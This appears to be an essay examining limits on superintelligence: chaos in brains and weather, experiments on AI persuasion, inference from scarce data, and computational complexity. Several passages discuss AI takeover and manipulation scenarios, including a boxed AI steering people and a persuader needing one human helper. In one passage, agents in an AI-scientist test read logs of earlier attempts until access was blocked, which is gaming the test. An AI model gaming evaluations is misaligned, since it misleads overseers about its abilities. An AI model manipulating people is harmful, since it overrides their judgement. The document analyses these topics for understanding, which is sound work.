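In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the same reasoning to AI. They question the assumption that a superintelligence would vastly outperform people at almost everything. Their argument has five steps:

1. Chaotic systems amplify small errors exponentially, and every measurement contains some error.
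2. In some systems the amplification starts with atoms, where heat and quantum effects create uncertainty that no instrument can remove.
3. Parts of the human brain, and therefore some human behaviour, may be among these systems.
4. Even an unlimited intelligence could not reliably predict that behaviour.
5. Manipulation is easier for someone who can predict how a person will respond, so a superintelligence might find people harder to manipulate than many expect.

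Physics and mathematics support the argument's claims about errors and atoms. Whether brains amplify atomic uncertainty and how much prediction a manipulator needs are empirical questions.

The argument from chaos works best against stories in which an AI's plan depends on predicting a long chain of events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events that ends with factories building deadly nanomachines. Some event in such a chain would depend on a chaotic system, so the AI could not foresee the result. However, few people's worries about AI rest on this story, according to the same page.

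A more serious possibility is that an AI could simulate a particular person's brain, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the person the one that worked best. If the brain is chaotic, the simulation and the person would soon diverge, even if the copy were as accurate as physics allows. AI Impacts estimates that the chaotic parts of the brain can be predicted at most about a second ahead.

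Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make human-level AI harder to build. Some people have used the difficulty of simulating a brain as an upper bound on the difficulty of building such an AI, and if neurons amplify the uncertainty in their molecules, a simulation would have to include the molecules. But an AI doesn't have to match what one particular brain does next. If the brain uses chaos as a source of randomness, a computer could use a random number generator instead. Today's AI systems also reached their abilities without simulating a brain.

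### What the evidence on brains shows

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments at scales from molecules to societies and finds both chaotic and regular behaviour at nearly every scale. Single neurons from sea slugs and lobsters can fire chaotically, sometimes in conditions close to those in a living animal. In a small network of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the network's state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, measuring the state a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by at most a tenth of a second.

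Sensory systems can switch between order and chaos. When researchers flashed a light at salamander and human retinas fewer than nine times a second, the neurons responded to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 it repeated only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit recognises a smell it has learned.

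Evidence about the whole brain is less clear. Each electrode on the scalp picks up signals from millions of neurons, and researchers disagree about whether the normal signal is chaos or noise. During an epileptic seizure, the signal is clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A forecast that started with an error of one part in a million would stay useful for six to ten seconds.

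None of these experiments traces uncertainty all the way from atoms to behaviour. Atomic uncertainty would not reach behaviour if some level in between were regular, for example if a neuron's firing depended only on the average behaviour of its molecules. AI Impacts thinks the uncertainty probably does carry all the way through in some important part of the brain in some circumstances, but says this is hard to show. Some birds seem to sense the Earth's magnetic field through a quantum effect in their eyes, but AI Impacts knows of no evidence for anything similar in the human brain.

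Longer recordings also suggest a mixture of order and chaos. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 20 people over 3 to 12 days, as they talked, slept and used phones and computers. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted behaviour. Changes in behaviour came with bursts of rapid activity in which the networks moved chaotically through many configurations.

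Predicting behaviour is also much easier than predicting neurons. A teacher knows that the class will get up when the bell rings, although no one could say which neurons will fire. So even if a brain's exact state can be predicted only one second ahead, its owner's behaviour may be predictable further ahead.

### Planning without exact predictions

Critics replied that the argument would rule out human planning too. People can't predict these chaotic systems either, yet they run airlines and have landed on the Moon. Chaos would hold back AI much more than it holds back people only if people had already found most of the predictable patterns in the world, and continuing progress in science suggests that they haven't.

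Planners can often avoid the chaotic parts of a problem. Heninger points out that professional pinball players avoid the bumpers by catching the ball on a flipper and shooting it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flipper. He presents this as evidence that chaos limits skill, since players have to give up on part of the table. But they can still score very highly this way, so the limit on predicting the ball doesn't keep them from winning.

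Planners can also control a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead. Suppose a machine could nudge the pinball after every bounce and aim it to within a tenth of a millimetre. On a fairly direct hit, the ball would be about half a millimetre off course at the next bumper. By correcting it there each time, the machine could keep the ball between the bumpers indefinitely. This takes less precision than forecasting many bounces ahead, because the error grows for only one bounce before the machine corrects it. Fusion researchers use the same method when they hold an unstable plasma in place with magnets that respond within a fraction of a second. Some systems can be stabilised without measuring them at all. For example, a rigid pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

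According to AI Impacts, a controller must act faster than errors grow, and its signals must be able to cancel whatever disturbs the system. If the disturbance comes from atoms deep inside a brain, nobody outside can cancel it, so complete control of a brain is impossible. Persuasion is easier, because people reveal a lot about their state of mind in what they say, and the persuader can choose the next sentence accordingly. But these corrections end with the conversation, so someone who walks away from a manipulative AI may drift back to their own opinions.

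The statistics of unpredictable events are often predictable. A casino can't predict a spin of the roulette wheel but can count on a profit over a year. Heninger and Johnson accept this for simple chaotic systems and expect that a superintelligence could be better at such statistics than people are. They add that in some systems, possibly including the brain, the odds change chaotically, so past averages don't predict future ones.

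A good planner also chooses plans that don't depend on unpredictable details. For example, a plan that requires one person to use a certain tone of voice next Tuesday will probably fail, but a plan to copy a program onto ten thousand computers can succeed even if a few hundred of them break.

AI Impacts concedes much of this. It discusses an essay in which Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters most for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts finds this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and because chaos makes the advantage of intelligence smaller than one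 might expect but not close to zero.

### The two-week weather limit

Weather is the standard example of chaos. Meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast daily weather more than about two weeks ahead. That estimate goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a stricter limit than the horizon formula implies. Errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to larger features. Each improvement in measurement may therefore extend the forecast by less than the one before. If the first adds a week, the second half a week, the third a quarter of a week, and so on, the total never exceeds two weeks, however good the instruments become. Later models have moved the limit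 only a little. In one study, cutting measurement errors to a tenth of today's level extended useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. They ran a forecast from the recorded weather on a past date, compared it with what happened, and calculated how to adjust the starting weather to bring the two closer. They repeated this many times. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In 61 forecasts calculated with more decimal places, some skill lasted 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in weather records, so the real atmosphere could plausibly have started in the adjusted state.

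This result can't be used to make a 30-day forecast, because Vonich and Hakim could find the right starting weather only by knowing what came next. GraphCast is itself chaotic, with small errors doubling about once a day. At that rate, a 30-day forecast must start with errors around a billion times smaller than those acceptable at the end.

It is also unclear whether the adjustments corrected the weather records or made up for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted weather to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, after four days, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast at that point.

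In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tested this by keeping the starting weather fixed and adjusting GraphCast instead. Fitting extra parameters equal to a quarter of 1 per cent of the model's size cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent, as much as changing the starting weather had. Adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast reduced the error further, but may simply have fitted the model to weather that had already happened. Vonich and Hakim write that this makes them less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer limit to prediction.

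Some weather patterns stay predictable longer than others. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that the 14-day limit applies to predicting the complete state of the atmosphere. The prediction horizon for any one pattern is the information available about it at the start, divided by the rate at which chaos destroys that information. Very large atmospheric waves change slowly, so forecasters can predict them further ahead than storms.

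The weather gives some support to both sides. Decades of faster computers and better satellites have not produced reliable daily forecasts a month ahead, and a superintelligence might not produce them either. Yet people cope with this limit by building storm drains, buying insurance, and waiting for a good five-day forecast before launching a rocket.

### How well AI persuades people

AI Impacts suggested checking its claim about manipulation against the most effective brainwashing people have carried out on each other, but had not done so. Experiments on persuasion now provide a different test.

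*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including debaters and canvassers. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

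| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21.

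The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. An AI can supply more claims without predicting how a particular brain will respond. Tailoring a message to its reader may not help much, since Argyle (2025) found little evidence that customised political messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one.

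These results weaken the argument that people are hard to manipulate because their brains are unpredictable. Of the participants who initially opposed a statement, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. An AI could predict that about half of opponents would change their minds without being able to predict which ones. That is enough to influence a vote, and it can be enough when the AI needs only one person's help. If each of ten people has an independent 20 per cent chance of agreeing to a request, the chance that at least one agrees is 89 per cent.

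But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

Covert persuasion has been much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

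*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI is persuading people on a large scale outside experiments, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also suggests that AI's persuasive ability may be hard to turn into influence.

These weak results have simpler possible explanations than chaos in the brain. A single open conversation moved opinion by 21 points, which would not have happened if brains were too unpredictable to influence. A chatbot that waits for a subject to come up may get few chances to argue, and few people outside a paid study will spend 14 minutes debating policy with a machine. An AI that people consulted every day about politics might therefore have much more influence, even if it could predict their individual responses no better than today's chatbots.

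## What can be inferred from few observations

A weather forecaster already knows the physical laws that govern air, but someone studying a new phenomenon has to work out its laws first. A small amount of data can rule out only a limited number of explanations. The fewer observations an AI needs, the less time it has to wait for experiments.

Yudkowsky made the best-known claim about how much can be inferred from few observations in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and over about a month and a half they spell out a message of 4,194,304 bits. The message is a picture of objects in a universe with different physics. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, each a single frame of the senders' video. People build theories in the years between frames, and the fifth frame looks almost exactly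 as they predicted.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would need at most three frames to invent general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though the AI might think Newton's theory more probable. Yudkowsky adds that the AI might guess general relativity from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

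The AI needs a third frame to estimate how the apple's speed changes, because two frames give only a single speed. At 30 frames a second, an apple released from rest at the first frame falls half a centimetre by the second and 2.2 centimetres by the third. But constant acceleration can fit any three positions along a line, so the AI would need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration was constant.

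### How much data can settle

Bayes' rule describes how data $D$ should change the odds between two hypotheses, $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds before seeing the data. If the data are twice as probable under $A$ as under $B$, the odds double, which is one bit of evidence. If the data are equally probable under both, the odds stay the same, no matter how intelligent the observer is. Picking one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits.

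More computing cannot make up for missing data. Let $X$ be the truth, $Y$ the data and $Z$ anything a computer calculates from the data alone. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

An AI that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate may bring out digits that a person would miss. But if the blur has destroyed a digit, the AI can only fill it in using general information about number plates.

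Fano's inequality turns a shortage of information into a minimum rate of error. With $M$ equally likely hypotheses, the chance of picking the wrong one is at least

$$1 - \frac{I(X;Y) + 1}{\log_2 M}$$

If the data provide 10 bits of information about which of a million hypotheses is true, any method for picking the true one will be wrong at least 45 per cent of the time. A method can come close to that rate if the data reveal the answer about half the time and reveal nothing otherwise.

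These results depend on the observer's starting hypotheses and their starting probabilities. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to choose both. His method treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives a program of $K$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-K}$, so shorter programs count for more. It discards programs that contradict the data and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest.

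Suppose a program of $K$ bits really does generate the data. Each time the vote favours the wrong bit, more than half the weight is on programs that fail to predict the right one. Discarding them at least doubles the true program's share. That share starts at $2^{-K}$ or more and can never exceed 1, so the method makes at most $K$ wrong predictions, however long the data continue. When chance affects the data, a similar argument limits the total squared error:

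$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the true probability that bit $t$ is a 1, $M_t$ is the method's estimate, and $K$ is the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities.

A frame from a small colour webcam contains about seven million bits, while the equations of general relativity might fit in a program of a few thousand. The number of bits therefore doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's claim. However, a program that reproduces the video must also describe the apple, the lighting and the camera, which probably takes far more bits than the law of gravity. The bound also covers only predictions. If two programs with different laws predict the same video, Solomonoff's method cannot determine which law is true.

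### The ideal learner

Genewein and colleagues use an agent called AIXI as the upper limit on machine intelligence. AIXI combines Solomonoff's prediction method with planning. It considers every computable world that fits its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No method has a smaller total prediction error than Solomonoff's when errors are averaged over all computable worlds, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. That average performance is an upper limit on data efficiency, though a method built for one kind of world could do better in that world.

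No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to solve the halting problem to rule out programs that run forever without producing output. Researchers have written approximations that improve with more computing, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains. There are about $10^{2408}$ programs of 8,000 bits, and no machine could try them all, even at the ultimate laptop's $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. A real AI would need shortcuts to find the promising hypotheses.

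The ceiling is also vague when data are scarce, because a program's length depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, which could change which theory ranks first after three frames but hardly matters after years of observations.

Yudkowsky knew that Solomonoff's method was only an ideal. He used it to answer people who say that finite data limit what anyone can deduce and then assume that the limit must be close to what humans achieve. The ideal shows that the limit is above human performance, but not how close to it a machine with limited computing power could get.

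### The falling apple

If the apple falls a distance $h$ of one metre, relativity changes its motion by a fraction of about

$$\frac{gh}{c^2} \approx \frac{9.8 \times 1}{(3 \times 10^8)^2} \approx 10^{-16}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity at the Earth's surface. The apple ends up about $10^{-16}$ metres from where Newton's theory would put it, less than a tenth of the width of a proton. Relativity also makes gravity at the Earth's surface stronger by about one part in a billion, but on video this would look the same as a slightly heavier Earth.

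A webcam image about a thousand pixels high locates the apple to roughly one part in a thousand, so the measurement error is $10^{13}$ times larger than the effect. If the errors are random, each frame provides about $7 \times 10^{-27}$ bits of evidence for one theory over the other. Collecting one bit would take more than $10^{26}$ frames, or over $10^{17}$ years of video.

Any preference between the two theories must therefore come from the prior. If relativity takes 50 more bits to write down than Newton's theory in the AI's language, it starts at odds of about $10^{15}$ to 1 against, and observing the apple does not change those odds. An AI that could keep track of enormous numbers of hypotheses might still include relativity among them. The mathematics would not be an obstacle, since Riemann had invented the geometry before Einstein needed it.

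Yudkowsky's narrow claim may therefore be true, but the AI could have written down the same equations before it saw the apple. The video would be evidence of a world with objects and steady acceleration, which a huge number of possible laws would allow.

### The critique and the replies

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique in 2023. He reads Yudkowsky as making a stronger claim, that the AI would give Newton's theory a high probability after three frames and relativity a fairly high one after seeing one apple and one blade of grass. He argues that a theory counts as deduced only if it is usable, since a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations.

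His main objection is that the video doesn't show masses attracting each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons, which would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds of weightlessness. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. In the video, the apples fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory to anyone who doesn't know about the Earth. To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to imagine an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

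A simpler explanation is that the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or that the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship example is awkward for titotal's argument, because Einstein began from the idea that someone in a closed box cannot tell steady acceleration from gravity. But Einstein also had special relativity, his 1905 theory of space and time, which drew on decades of experiments with light and electricity.

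The AI also can't assume that the pictures show a real world. The apple and grass in titotal's essay were computer graphics, made without using either theory of gravity. More frames would help less and less, because once the AI has found the apple's acceleration, the next thousand frames would mostly give it the same information.

Some readers replied that an image contains much more than a moving dot. Shadows and reflections carry information about light, and physicists reached relativity through the theory of light. According to titotal, a webcam doesn't record enough for this, because it measures only three broad bands of colour and the AI wouldn't know what they were. Others doubted that Newton's theory is simpler than relativity. They argued that it looks simple to people who take flat space for granted, but that an AI equally familiar with curved geometry might find relativity just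 as natural. In response, titotal said that Einstein's equations become long when written out in full, and that a constant downward force is simpler than either theory.

The disagreement about simplicity affects which theory the AI would list first, but the frames of the apple could not confirm that choice. Wider knowledge matters much more. An AI trained on human writing already knows the results of centuries of experiments, and titotal agrees that no real AI would be as restricted as one that had only a few frames. If earlier data have ruled out all but two theories, a new observation that would mean nothing on its own may be enough to decide between them.

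### Choosing what to observe

An observer who can act can also create situations in which the theories predict different things. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in 1798 by hanging a rod with small balls near lead balls of about 160 kilograms and shielding it from draughts. As titotal points out, such an experiment cannot happen by accident. Relativity's effects also become measurable with the right equipment:

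| Observation | Effect of relativity | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple falling one metre | One part in $10^{16}$ | No webcam |
| Clock raised by one metre | Runs faster by one part in $10^{16}$ | The best atomic clocks |
| Mercury's orbit | Turns by an extra hundredth of a degree a century | Telescope records over many decades |
| Starlight passing the edge of the Sun | Bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree | Photographs taken during an eclipse |

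The effect on the clock is about as small as the effect on the apple, so the difficulty with the apple comes from the instrument.

Action can also separate cause from correlation. If people who own umbrellas see more rain, records alone may not show whether umbrellas cause rain, but handing out umbrellas at random and comparing the rainfall would.

Information limits action as well. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved in 2000 that a controller's ability to bring a system into order depends on what it has measured. Let $\Delta H$ be the number of bits by which the controller reduces uncertainty about the system's state. Then

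$$\Delta H_{\text{with measurement}} \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;C)$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the most that a fixed action can achieve without looking, and $I(X;C)$ is the information the controller has about the system's initial state $X$.

Suppose a robot has to turn on 20 switches, each randomly on or off, and can only flip a switch or leave it alone. Flipping switches without seeing them leaves them just as random. If the robot can see 12 of them, it can set those correctly, but 8 bits of uncertainty remain, and the chance that all 20 end up on is one in 256. A master lever that turns every switch on would remove all 20 bits without any measurement. The theorem therefore limits plans that must be adapted to the details of a situation, while plans that work in every case need little information.

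A machine needs at least $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3, bits of new information per bounce to keep a pinball on course, because each bounce multiplies errors at least fivefold.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a test of how well AI chooses experiments. ARIA built five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike the laws on Earth. AI agents had up to 24 hours to find the rules, using three to six simulated instruments in each world. In the chemistry world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics.

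ARIA counted each model's best run out of three and did not penalise wrong rules, so the scores are generous. But the agents could not have remembered the answers from their training, and scores had risen sharply over six months. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts. Reading the logs was an efficient way to get information but spoiled the test, so ARIA had to block access.

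### An AI that learned orbits but not gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI that predicts orbits would also learn the law behind them. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is exact.

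Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further on examples of the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's law should have needed few examples, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. Yet even after training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. They also used a program to search for the formula that best matched the model's predictions in each of five sets of simulated solar systems, and got five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on a cosine of a cosine of one mass and not on distance.

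A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law. Receiving the masses gave it an advantage, because light and heavy objects fall alike, so we can infer very little about a planet's mass from its own orbit. But this advantage doesn't explain the poor results in our solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same from one example to the next.

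Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict moves in the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. Prediction probably wasn't enough because training a model to predict moves does little to teach it to distinguish boards that allow the same next moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits partly to how the transformer received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate labels, so the model had to learn that neighbouring labels meant neighbouring places, and it did so only roughly. Liu's team used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small mistakes from building up. Given a long record of past positions, the model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.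 When it saw only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

That last restriction contains some physics, because in Newton's theory two recent positions, a short time apart, are enough to calculate the next one. Ellipses and forces predict the same orbits, so the orbits alone couldn't determine which description the model learned. That depended on the assumptions Liu and colleagues built in, much as the answer for the apple has to depend on the prior. Their assumptions were fairly general, however, and they didn't have to give the model the law of gravity.

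### The 1911 test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes judging AI by whether it can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. An AI trained on the knowledge of 1911 would have much more to work with than one watching an apple, because physicists already had special relativity and astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory.

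The test can't be run on today's leading models because their training data already includes relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to act as if it were in an earlier year does not reliably remove its later knowledge. Researchers have to train new models on old text.

The independent researcher Michael Hla tested a model called Machina Mirabilis, which was trained on text from before 1900. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and also Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes the results. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Most of the time it failed, and it often imitated the language of old physics without connecting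 the ideas.

These failures are weak evidence about what stronger AI could do, because the models are small. *GPT-1905*, a similar model with a slightly later cutoff, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. This model can't be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was already 15 years old by then, but it shows how limited such models still are. After being shown examples of computer programs, it could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. In one case it turned a program that encoded a message into one that decoded it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

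Old text is also hard to use. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. They estimate they could collect more than a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cutoff would leave less text. A model might therefore fail the test because it had too little text to learn to reason well, even if a stronger reasoner could have found relativity from the same physics.

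A success could be misleading too, because later knowledge leaks into the training data through wrongly dated documents and modern footnotes. Talkie, for example, had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A right answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. For relativity, the leak could be as small as a later editor's note in a physics book, and a test on famous events might miss it. Chatbot training can also add modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used present-day AI to grade talkie's answers during this training.

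Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by generalising from observations. He argues that Einstein also could not have deduced the theory's starting assumptions, because deduction needs assumptions to begin with, so Einstein had to invent them. Zahavy considers language models structurally incapable of inventing such assumptions, although they could plausibly work out the consequences.

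History supports the first half of his argument. Einstein needed few new observations because he already had strong expectations about what a law of physics should look like. The claim that language models can never invent assumptions is harder to defend. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiment, regards this as real conceptual progress because the AI introduced small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. In mathematics, a proof can confirm that a new idea works, but confirming Einstein's theory took until 1919, when astronomers photographed an eclipse and measured how far the Sun bent the starlight.

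## Hard problems and what AI can solve in practice

An AI with all the data it needs may still be unable to finish the calculation. Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows as the problem gets bigger. For many useful problems, every known method that always works soon becomes too slow to use, and some people conclude that greater intelligence won't help an AI much.

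### P, NP and the worst case

Suppose a host is deciding which of 100 people to invite to a party and has a set of conditions to meet. Each condition involves at most three people, for example "invite Ann or Ben, or leave out Carl". This is the 3-SAT problem described earlier, with a true-or-false variable for whether each person is invited. Checking a proposed guest list takes one pass through the conditions. But there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible lists, and a machine that checked $10^{16}$ a second would need about four million years to check them all.

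A problem is in P if a computer can always solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP, but nobody knows whether it is in P. In the early 1970s, computer scientists proved that a computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT, so a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for them all. A problem with this property is NP-hard. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is also NP-hard.

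Clever methods can be faster than trying every possibility. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 method that solves 3-SAT in about $1.618^n$ steps. At $10^{16}$ steps a second, it would solve the party problem in 22 hours, but with 200 guests it would need $2 \times 10^{18}$ years. These are worst-case times, for the hardest set of conditions with that number of guests.

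If P ≠ NP, no method solves every 3-SAT problem quickly, but most of the problems people meet in practice could still be easy. If P = NP, the fast method might take $n^{100}$ steps for a problem of size $n$, which would be useless even when $n$ is 10. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers, so robots that wanted to defeat humanity would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

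### Naam's case against a fast takeoff

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam used this kind of difficulty to argue against a fast takeoff. His main example was computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet chemists still struggle to simulate molecules, because even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times as much computing for a molecule twice the size. Naam thought designing a more intelligent mind was probably a problem of this sort, or worse.

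A reader of Naam's blog turned the idea into a simple model. A team with an intelligence of 1 builds an AI with an intelligence of 2. The work needed to build an AI rises with the square of its intelligence, while the work an AI can do rises only in proportion to its intelligence. An AI of intelligence $x$ can therefore build a successor of intelligence

$$2\sqrt{x}$$

The second AI reaches 2.83, the third 3.36 and the fourth 3.67, and no later one exceeds 4. If the work rises with the cube of intelligence, the limit is 2.83.

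The model assumes a fixed amount of hardware, as Gwern points out. If the number of AIs instead doubles with each generation and their work adds up, the same square law gives 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with no ceiling. Real research teams' efforts don't add up so neatly, and the AIs would need twice as much hardware each time. But the example shows that the ceiling comes from the hardware assumption at least as much as from the difficulty of the problem. Even with fixed hardware, the model ends with an AI four times as capable as the whole team that built the first one. The square law is also a guess based on chemistry, because nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing a mind grows.

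### Gwern's eight steps

Naam left some of his reasoning unstated. Gwern fills in the gaps and gets an argument with eight steps:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except at small sizes.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
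5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. AI will therefore have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each of the first five questionable or false.

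Even if most tasks are NP-hard, that describes their worst cases, and ordinary cases can be easier. People have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million places around the world that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest. One planning program solved a problem with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds.

A SAT solver looks for a setting of true-or-false variables that meets a list of conditions. It guesses the value of one variable, follows the consequences, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a new condition that rules out that combination, which often eliminates an enormous number of settings at once. Some problems still take this method exponentially many steps. One is proving that if there is one more pigeon than there are holes, two pigeons must share a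 hole. The number of steps grows exponentially with the number of pigeons, even though a person can see the answer by counting.

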